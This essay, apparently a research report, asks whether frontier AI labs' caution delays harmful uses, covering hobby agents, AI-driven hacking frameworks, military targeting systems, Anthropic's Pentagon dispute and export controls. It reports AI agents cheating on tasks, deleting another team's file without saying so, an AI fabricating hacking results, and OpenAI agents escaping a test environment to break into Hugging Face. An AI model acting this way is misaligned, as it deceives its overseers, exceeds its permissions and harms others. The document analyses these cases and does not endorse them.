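These numbers are evidence against the claim that restraint doesn't delay use. On the generous assumption that OpenClaw had four users for every star on GitHub, it had about a million users in early March, a tenth of the number who set up Muse accounts in six weeks. Many Muse accounts may be idle, so the gap in actual use could be smaller. But if the companies waited nine months longer than Steinberger partly out of caution, their caution delayed a large share of the use.

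### Whether OpenClaw hurried the laboratories

That conclusion would be weaker if OpenClaw made the companies act sooner. It did get their attention. Roytburg reports that both Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took an interest in Steinberger. On February 14, 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a nonprofit foundation would look after OpenClaw. Meta now owns Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January and became famous alongside OpenClaw.

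*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) notes that companies' private agents are often inspired by open-source projects like OpenClaw or built directly from their code. If the weaknesses are inherent in the design, as Wang and colleagues believe, companies may have copied some of them too.

This is decent evidence that OpenClaw influenced what the companies built, but weaker evidence that it affected when they released their agents. OpenAI had been selling agents for a year before it hired Steinberger, and Dots came out seven months after that. Evidence that OpenClaw brought Dots forward would be an earlier OpenAI schedule with a later release date. Axios's report that Anthropic, Nvidia and Perplexity fast-tracked their agents is more direct, although those companies may not have been holding anything back for safety reasons.

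Microsoft is the closest example of a leading company dropping its objections to a risky product after seeing it succeed. In February 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus. By May, Microsoft was testing a product based on OpenClaw among its own staff. But this was an internal test rather than a release, and Microsoft may have been trying to fix the problems Nadella had complained about.

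OpenClaw's popularity also prompted caution. In March 2026, the Chinese government restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks because of security concerns. Meanwhile, several Chinese local governments were announcing support for businesses built around it.

### Attacks run largely by AI

Hackers use the same kind of software to attack other people. In the best-known early case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to do most of the work in a campaign against about 30 organizations. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes the AI as handling several stages of the operation, from studying the targets to analyzing what it found. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, calls the campaign a complete change in cyberwarfare.

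Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated what it had achieved and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results and broke into only a few of their targets.

The group put an immature system to real use, but it was built on a frontier laboratory's ordinary commercial product, so Anthropic's restraint cannot have created the opportunity.

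A year later, attackers had cheaper options. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organizations on protecting their computers, said on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency largely blamed software called *agentic offensive frameworks*, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorized access to models that companies offer only through their own services. Open-weight models had therefore become good enough for this work, even though they lagged the frontier by several months.

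The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes how such a framework works. A person sets a goal, and the software divides it into steps, runs the necessary tools and uses the results to choose what to try next. It can do this against many targets at once. In the campaigns investigators have documented, people still chose the targets and supervised the work.

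Most of the recent warnings involve ARTEX, a free program that lets organizations test their own defenses. Its developers released it in July 2026, and hackers were misusing it by August. In October, a Chinese group called Vapor Panda used it to target more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries on several continents, according to the security company CrowdStrike. The group planted malicious software at nine of them, or less than 5%. Microsoft linked another Chinese group's use of ARTEX to attempts to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organizations.

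GitHub no longer hosted ARTEX after October 8, but copies continued to spread. The Hacker News cites a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some of the pages belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and more might have appeared if ARTEX had stayed on GitHub.

Break-ins appear to have risen sharply in Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count cannot show how many. Reports can also outnumber break-ins, because one break-in at a company that stores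 data for hundreds of others can produce hundreds of reports.

On December 5, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, because the Trump administration has ordered agencies to use that term. The FBI reported AI-driven campaigns around the world since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. It did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks, but it gave no total and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

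None of this shows how much additional damage AI has caused. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding far more weaknesses in their products, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. The NCSC's later statement could be consistent with this if hackers are using AI partly for attacks they would have carried out anyway. The agency also found that the frameworks exploited familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

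### Why attackers can put up with failure

A success rate below 5% would ruin most products, but it may be perfectly acceptable to a hacker. Suppose that each attempt costs *C*, a success is worth *B*, and a failure causes an additional loss of *L*. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*)*L*. Rearranging this gives the minimum success rate:

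*p* > (*C* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*)

The following invented figures show how much the answer depends on what failure costs.

| Who is using what | Cost of an attempt | Value of a success | Extra loss from a failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker with an agent | $20 | $5,000 | $0 | 0.4% |
| Hacker with a paid human team | $2,000 | $5,000 | $0 | 40% |
| Hacker whose failures give him away | $20 | $5,000 | $500 | 9.5% |
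| Office worker with an agent | $1 | $20 | $1,000 | 98% |

With the values in the first row, nine successes in 200 attempts would bring in $45,000 for $4,000 of computing. The human team would spend $400,000 for the same result, so it would have to choose its targets much more carefully. Even with the same model as the hacker, the office worker could sensibly let the agent act alone only if it worked almost every time.

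A hacker can use an unreliable agent early because he can discard failed attempts and doesn't bear the damage it does to a victim's computers. He need not be desperate, poor, fond of risk, or even behind the frontier. The weaker side in a war, by contrast, takes the risk because it is likely to lose anyway.

Agents that invent results make attempts more work, because somebody has to check their claims. But many claims in hacking are easy to check, such as whether a password works. It takes much longer to discover that an agent has misread a stolen document or made up part of a summary. Hackers are therefore likely to trust agents with break-ins sooner than with intelligence analysis.

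Failed attempts can also hurt the attacker. Martin reports that the NCSC considers the current frameworks "noisy", and so easy for defenders to detect. A failed attempt may alert the victim, who can then warn others. In the third row of the table, this raises the minimum success rate to 9.5%, and a campaign that succeeded less than 5% of the time would lose money. A spy agency that wants to stay hidden in a network for years has even more to lose from exposure, so the most capable agencies may have a reason to avoid such tools, although this did not deter the Chinese groups that used ARTEX.

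David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. A defensive agent that mistakes a doctor for an intruder could lock her out of a hospital's records. Defenders therefore have good reason to wait while attackers go ahead with equally unreliable software, but their caution may allow more attacks to succeed.

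### Whether trailing companies make less reliable agents

Hobbyists and hackers mostly build on other people's models, so the reliability of their agents depends partly on which companies made those models. If trailing companies cut corners to catch up, their models should misbehave more often. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results that allow a rough test of this. Part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios.

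Cheating here means appearing to complete a task through an improper shortcut, or breaking a limit along the way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times because the same model may cheat on one attempt but not on the next.

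| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The results initially appear to fit the theory. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat much less than competitors"). Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most. Grok 4.7 cheated even more. Its maker, SpaceXAI, was one of the trailing companies that Jackson expected to be tempted to ignore safety.

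But Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst score. It is a cheaper model from Google, which is a frontier laboratory by most standards, though Jackson counts it as trailing. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often, and a company's position in the race cannot explain such a large difference between its own models. Flash belongs to an earlier generation than Neon, and Google may have put less effort into training it to behave well. Flash's lower price alone does not explain the difference, since GPT-6.2 Sol is also cheaper than Astra and cheated almost as rarely.

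Small differences in the table may not mean much. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would get 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's result could come almost entirely from a single scenario, or from occasional cheating in many. The gap between 8% and 51% is much harder to explain by cheating in one or two scenarios, because Grok 4.7 must have cheated at least some of the time in 13 or more.

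Tests like this can also miss cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and warns that its figures are minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. If Gray Swan's method has a similar weakness, it would overstate the honesty of models that cheat more skillfully, which would favor the most capable models.

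The low cheating rates of the leading laboratories' models are also recent. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. This happened about a month before the earliest known misuse of ARTEX. By November, OpenAI had released the model with the lowest cheating rate in the table.

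Even if trailing companies make less reliable agents, the table cannot show why. They may knowingly accept more cheating to release sooner, or they may know less about how to prevent it. A more capable model may also cheat less because it can do the task properly.

For a hobbyist, the price of a model may matter more than who made it. An agent that runs all day processes a lot of text, so someone with little money has a reason to choose a cheap model, and some cheap models cheat far more than the best ones. His agent can be much less reliable than a richer user's, even if both run the same program and buy their models from the same frontier laboratory.

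## What caution at the frontier has delayed

Actors behind the frontier can fill a gap left by the leaders' caution only if the leaders are cautious. The American military is a good test because it has the largest budget of any military and can buy models from the leading laboratories. Its stated policy is to move quickly, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force.

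AI plays a growing role in the U.S. military's intelligence and targeting work, but autonomous drones are proving much harder to adopt, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

### Targeting software in Iran and Gaza

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helps American officers find and select targets. It has mostly relied on software that recognizes objects in images, but recently added language models. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said the military used to process fewer than 100 targets a day. Image recognition raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

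In the first 38 days of its war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed nearly 15 times as many. The comparison is rough, because one target may go through the system several times, but it suggests that finding targets no longer limited the bombing.

Maven assists the people who decide on strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it is still an early use of an unreliable technology for a lethal purpose. Steckler notes that military leaders and the laboratories have doubts about trusting language models with high-stakes decisions, because the models sometimes invent facts. One airstrike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers. A formal investigation is under way, and Steckler does not attribute the strike to AI.

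If the reports about it are right, Israel's Lavender system is a clearer case of a well-resourced state accepting an error rate it had measured. *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's report in +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the software scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Officers checked a sample of several hundred by hand and concluded that the software was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved wide use of the software's lists.

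If that rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The people misidentified reportedly included police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check whether each target is legitimate. The army has not published the sample behind the 90% figure, so outsiders cannot check it.

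Israel's use of Lavender is evidence that a state can accept a high risk of killing the wrong people without being weak or behind. Israel was far stronger than Hamas and did not need to take desperate risks to avoid defeat. Most of the harm from Lavender's mistakes fell on Palestinians, much as most of the harm from Russia's drone tests in Zaporizhzhia fell on Ukrainians. However, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people approved the attacks, and it was not an immature system if the army knew its error rate and found it acceptable.

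### Why the United States has few autonomous drones

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed defense officials, manufacturers, academics and Ukrainian soldiers about what slows the adoption of autonomous drones. He describes eight obstacles but does not sort them by motive. Sorting them that way gives some idea of how much of the delay could be due to caution at the frontier.

| Obstacle | One of Steckler's examples | Is it a safety concern? |
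|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best recognition software for small onboard computers performs about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Partly |
| Military culture | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopters | No |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared responsibility for buying one drone | No |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Mostly not |
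| Industry | American manufacturers struggle to replace cheap Chinese parts | No |
| Testing | An uncrewed helicopter needed six years after its first flight to win clearance | Yes |
| Training and integration | A warship captain postponed an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat | Partly |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Yes |

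Only testing and human oversight are mainly about safety. The warship captain also acted cautiously, but Steckler blames the lack of training and doctrine that would have given the captain a reason to trust the software. Technical problems are a borderline case. They involve caution if a military declines a drone because it keeps missing, but not if the military cannot build a working drone.

The table does not list how many months each obstacle adds, because Steckler does not measure delay that way. The Replicator program gives a better idea of the delay. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

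Two officials who worked on Replicator mainly blamed bureaucracy. The program had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and their slow contracting. A committee of the services chose the drones, and some of its members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. More caution might have helped, because limited testing had left the Switchblade unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine.

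The U.S. military can move faster when it knows what it wants. In the summer of 2025, it awarded a $30 million contract for an attack drone called LUCAS to SpektreWorks, a company that may have had only 15 employees. Less than a year later, it used LUCAS in combat against Iran, whose Shahed drone SpektreWorks had copied. Iran was the first to use this kind of cheap drone, but nothing in Steckler's account suggests that the United States had been holding one back for safety reasons.

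Ukraine's experience suggests that testing is not the main obstacle to autonomy, because the country has removed most of the delay that testing causes and still does not have large numbers of autonomous drones. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his side does not worry about failures: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Yet Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because people still fly better than the available software.

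The United States has also become less cautious in some ways. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. A Pentagon directive still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Steckler points out that "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. He wants the military to modernize testing and oversight rather than remove them, partly because soldiers will not use weapons they don't trust.

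The Pentagon is trying to fix its organizational problems by creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite its drone programs. It aims for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo of November 30 that DefenseScoop reported on in December 2026. A single command could help with split responsibilities like those that slowed Replicator, but it would not by itself make drones better at telling soldiers from civilians.

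### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented refusal by a frontier laboratory, because the two sides went to court. American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic let them use it to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Its terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

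In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Amodei, explained in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also thought that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, a problem that would remain even if Claude worked perfectly.

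Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

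Anthropic still refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Agencies that already relied on them, like the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label the same day and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

The work went mainly to other leading AI companies. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Google also signed a contract. Steckler reports that both companies faced criticism and resignations over accepting terms without the safeguards Anthropic had demanded.

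Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10. He said that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok, SpaceXAI's model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that these users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo justifying the ban, so he had an interest in describing the change as a success.

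The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, though she noted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. On September 25, in a separate case, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

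On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018.

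### A new supplier, but no known delay

Anthropic refused to allow two uses of Claude and lost all its other work for the Pentagon. The refusal changed the supplier of that other work but caused little visible delay, and the military could keep using Claude while it moved to other models. The phase-out was due to end on August 27, six months after February 27, but two weeks after the deadline about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved.

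It is harder to tell whether the refusal delayed an autonomous weapon. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the Pentagon had one ready for Claude, and no public evidence shows that it has since put another company's language model in one. The refusal may therefore have delayed nothing, or it may have delayed a secret project. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions, Anthropic would have had to trust it to follow them, because the company had no technical means to enforce its terms and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

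Hegseth's remark about other vendors is still some of the most direct evidence for the claim about cause. A frontier developer held back, and a customer said it would go elsewhere and then did. But OpenAI and Google are also frontier laboratories, so the customer mostly replaced one leading developer with others.

SpaceXAI is a better example of a laggard. Its Grok 4.7 cheated far more often than Anthropic's models in Gray Swan's tests, so Anthropic's refusal may have moved some military work to a less reliable model. But the Pentagon may use a different version of Grok, and Gray Swan tested ordinary tasks, not military ones.

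The Pentagon's computer systems may be slowing its use of AI more than any AI lab's caution. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. The platform had recently added ChatGPT and Grok, so better models alone had not solved the problem.

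The government also kept some ties with Anthropic. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news reports cited by the court said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

### OpenAI's lost weeks

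On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, Axios reported. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Together, the pauses lasted about three and a half weeks, though the first affected only part of the company's training.

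During the second pause, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, by the 17th at the latest, when Epoch AI published a comparison that included it. Customers therefore waited between one day and just under seven weeks longer for a new Astra model, or about two and a half to five weeks if OpenAI had been aiming for mid-October.

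The time lost to the pauses should not be added to this figure. If the pauses held up GPT-6.2 Astra, the wait until November already includes that time. Customers also lost little because, as Gangwar notes, GPT-6 Astra had come out in September and two more GPT-6 models had followed it. OpenAI launched Dots that same month, so it was not holding back agents in general.

No developer behind the frontier seems to have filled the gap. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, but Anthropic is a frontier laboratory. The best candidate is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it was still about two months behind the frontier by Raschka's measure when Moonshot released its parameters on November 4. It could not have replaced a model that was supposed to improve substantially on GPT-6 Astra. Hackers had been misusing ARTEX since August, before OpenAI canceled anything.

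A laggard can overtake a frontier laboratory only if the laboratory's delay is longer than the laggard's lag. If open-weight developers are four months behind, a seven-week delay still leaves them more than two months behind. Even the shortest estimate of the lag, 64 days, is longer than seven weeks. A year's delay would be long enough, unless the laggards depend on the laboratory's releases to make progress. Every frontier laboratory would also have to delay, since otherwise another one would probably release a similar model first.

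By this reasoning, short pauses are unlikely to let laggards take the lead in language models. The reasoning is less reassuring for small drones that select their own targets, because the software they need is free and the hardware is cheap. If a frontier military hesitates to use such a drone, a laggard may need no time to catch up.

### Whether talk of a race lowers standards

Fear that someone else will go first can make a frontier actor less careful. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that this is happening with military AI. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry.

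Chauncey Starr was a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. He thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate risks, while the public and its representatives decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. The United States developed public safety standards for nuclear technology even during its arms race with the Soviet Union.

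Governments have not agreed on any comparable limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies have set their own limits instead, and have used a supposed race with China to justify weaker ones. They expect weaker limits to make the United States less secure by allowing unreliable systems that an enemy can manipulate.

Some of the Pentagon's behavior fits this argument. Hegseth's strategy has a section on responsible AI titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and the strategy requires the Pentagon's AI contracts to allow any lawful use. Anthropic, too, weakened its safety policy because it feared that less careful rivals would set the pace. But lower standards may have causes other than talk of a race. The cuts to the testing office, for example, came in a year when the Pentagon was also reducing its workforce and trying to buy weapons faster.

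OpenAI and Anthropic are partial exceptions. Both compete intensely, yet OpenAI canceled a model and Anthropic gave up its military business over two restrictions. Competition may have made them less cautious, but it did not remove their caution entirely.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard for judging military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a good reason not to approve a system just because its average error rate matches a person's, but a less convincing reason to ignore the alternatives to that system. If a software-guided drone would replace an artillery barrage, a commander needs to know which would kill more civilians.

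If talk of a race encourages haste, the prediction that laggards will deploy first can be self-defeating. A frontier actor that accepts the prediction may lower its standards and deploy before any laggard does. Restraint would then fail because the leaders abandoned it, even if no laggard was close to having the system.

### Whether an early lead would last

Carnegie AI Safety argues that a laggard's early lead in drones could be temporary, which would give leaders less reason to panic. Cheap drones currently help weaker armies, but the essay predicts that future ones will carry language models that plan an entire mission, from launch to attack. Such drones would need data on their targets' locations and surroundings. The United States and China collect far more of this data than anyone else, using satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies. In 2024, the US military's Maven system was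 already receiving 179 live data streams.

In the essay's simplified account of the first strikes on Iran, information about a target had to leave the country, pass through Maven and return as an order to a weapon, which could take hours. Drones already overhead could receive the information directly and plan the strike themselves, perhaps in minutes. An army with the same drones but worse information would gain much less from them. The essay treats such fast strikes as a concern because they would leave little time for a person to review an attack.

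The crash in Zaporizhzhia somewhat supports the argument, since better data on building heights might have prevented it. Steckler also notes that image-based navigation works best for aircraft that fly high enough to compare their camera images with satellite pictures, which favors countries with good satellites. Low-flying FPV drones have no equivalent source of images.

But a military may not be able to use the data it collects. In 2024, an Army official told an interviewer that the service's data was "in pretty tough shape" for training AI because it was scattered and unlabeled. The Navy was saving only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produced. Live data also cannot help a drone that jamming has cut off. The essay suggests sending the data through narrow beams of light, which would be harder to jam, but the equipment would add weight and cost to a small drone.

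Steckler also reports that language models capable of reasoning run far too slowly on a small drone's computer to make decisions in battle. Larger aircraft can carry better computers and sensors, and he thinks capable autonomy is probably close for some of them, such as the uncrewed jets that will accompany American fighters. He expects the United States may end up with a small number of large autonomous aircraft and many cheap drones that people still control. In that case, the advantage in data would matter first for aircraft that most laggards could not afford.

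## Controls on components, drones and model weights

A militia that builds drones, or a hacker who downloads a model, can ignore every safety rule that Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon have adopted. But both depend on products that other people make. Governments can restrict the sale of those products, and manufacturers can limit what the products can do, so some restrictions may still apply to users who never agreed to them.

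### Data-center chips and $249 boards

The United States has effectively banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since early 2022, TechSpot reports. Elsewhere, its rules strictly limit exports of powerful data-center chips like Nvidia's H100 but do not typically bar sales of the small, low-power computers that robots use, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*.

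A dealer in Hong Kong can usually buy a Jetson Orin, the computer in Russia's AI drones, without breaking any rule. The violation happens when somebody sends it on to Russia.

Smugglers disguise chips as consumer gadgets, split them into small packages and route them through front companies in Turkey, Singapore, mainland China and Hong Kong. TechSpot reports that American investigators put the value of the Nvidia hardware smuggled in 2023 at about $17 million. How much that matters depends on the hardware. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $17 million buys about 570 data-center chips, far too few to train a leading language model. The Jetson module in the V2U costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*, so the same money would buy about 68,000 of them, and each drone needs only one.

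Customs officers would struggle to find shipments this small. China imported $349.4 billion of semiconductors in 2023, according to Fortune (2026). Even if all $17 million of Nvidia hardware had passed through China, it would have made up about $1 in every $20,000 of those imports.

Data-center chips are also easier to control for other reasons. A company training a large model needs thousands of them in one place, along with a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. Few customers buy on that scale, so a seller can investigate each one. Jetsons run on batteries, and students and hobbyists buy them one at a time. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), an entry in a Ukrainian intelligence catalog, identifies the computer in one Russian drone as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, a version for learning and prototyping.

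The Jetson is also replaceable. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports that Ukrainian specialists identified 35 electronic components in the missile. Because a missile needs all its essential parts, a control could work by cutting off just one, ideally one with no substitute. A general-purpose computer like the Jetson is a poor target because a designer who cannot get one model can use a slower or Chinese one.

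Companies probably evade controls on data-center chips as well. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But if the controls keep companies like Moonshot further behind the frontier, a leading laboratory could delay releasing a model for longer before one of them releases something similar. Controls on small boards don't have this benefit, because the drones that carry the boards don't need a frontier model.

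### Checking resellers and locating chips

Export controls depend on sellers finding out who their customers are. Nvidia has promised to cut off distributors that violate American rules, which gives a distributor that wants more stock from Nvidia a reason to check its customers, but gives no such reason to a shell company that exists for a single shipment.

Some sellers are willing to break export controls knowingly. Since 2023 China has prohibited the transfer of drones and related components to Russia or Ukraine for military purposes. Nordsint (2026), working with The Insider, posed as a Russian customer, told Chinese manufacturers that the parts were for military use, and found a network of companies willing to sell anyway. Better customer checks would not have stopped those sales, which only the Chinese authorities could have prevented, by punishing the sellers.

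Lawsuits might give manufacturers a stronger reason to track where their components go. In Texas, Ukrainian citizens are trying to hold American semiconductor companies liable for injuries from Russian airstrikes, arguing that the companies breached their duty by letting components fall into the wrong hands. When Fortune reported on the case in May 2026, a judge was about to hear arguments on whether Texas law allowed such a claim. If it does, manufacturers would have to weigh the cost of tracing their products against the cost of losing in court. That could improve checks by American companies, but it would not affect boards already on the secondhand market.

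Another proposal is to make chips confirm where they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in 2025, would require this for advanced chips. One method works as follows:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, so that another machine cannot answer in its place, and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is probably no more than 1,000 kilometers away.

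Location checks may help with data-center chips but would do almost nothing about small drones. A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow one proves little because the network may be congested, and no reply could mean that the chip is in Russia or that somebody has unplugged it. A regulator can ask the owner of a large data center why 500 chips have stopped answering, but nobody could follow up on every Jetson that a student has stopped using. A drone's computer also does not need to go online once its software is installed, and the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia had no radio link at all.

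### DJI's no-fly zones

A manufacturer can also restrict a finished product. The Chinese company DJI had 70% of the consumer drone market in 2015, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone (2016), so its decisions could affect most of the hobby drones in a war.

DJI used *geofencing*, which compares the drone's satellite position with a map of restricted areas. Fortune (2015) describes a system that warned pilots near a restricted area and stopped the drone from entering it, though users with verified accounts could unlock some areas themselves. The system was meant to keep careless hobbyists from flying near airports and crowded stadiums.

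In a video from August 2014, the Islamic State revealed that it was flying DJI Phantom drones. DJI added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria between February 25 and 27, 2017, during the offensive against the group in Mosul, according to IBTimes UK. The company would not tell VICE whether anyone had asked it to add the zones.

The group's drone bombings peaked that spring, after the zones came into force. The zones may have hindered some pilots, but they did not stop the campaign. DroneLife (2017) noted that getting around them was not considered difficult. The Islamic State reportedly covered the satellite receiver, which works because a drone without a position fix cannot detect that it is in a restricted area. DJI could have prevented its drones from flying without a satellite signal, but then honest customers could not have used them indoors.

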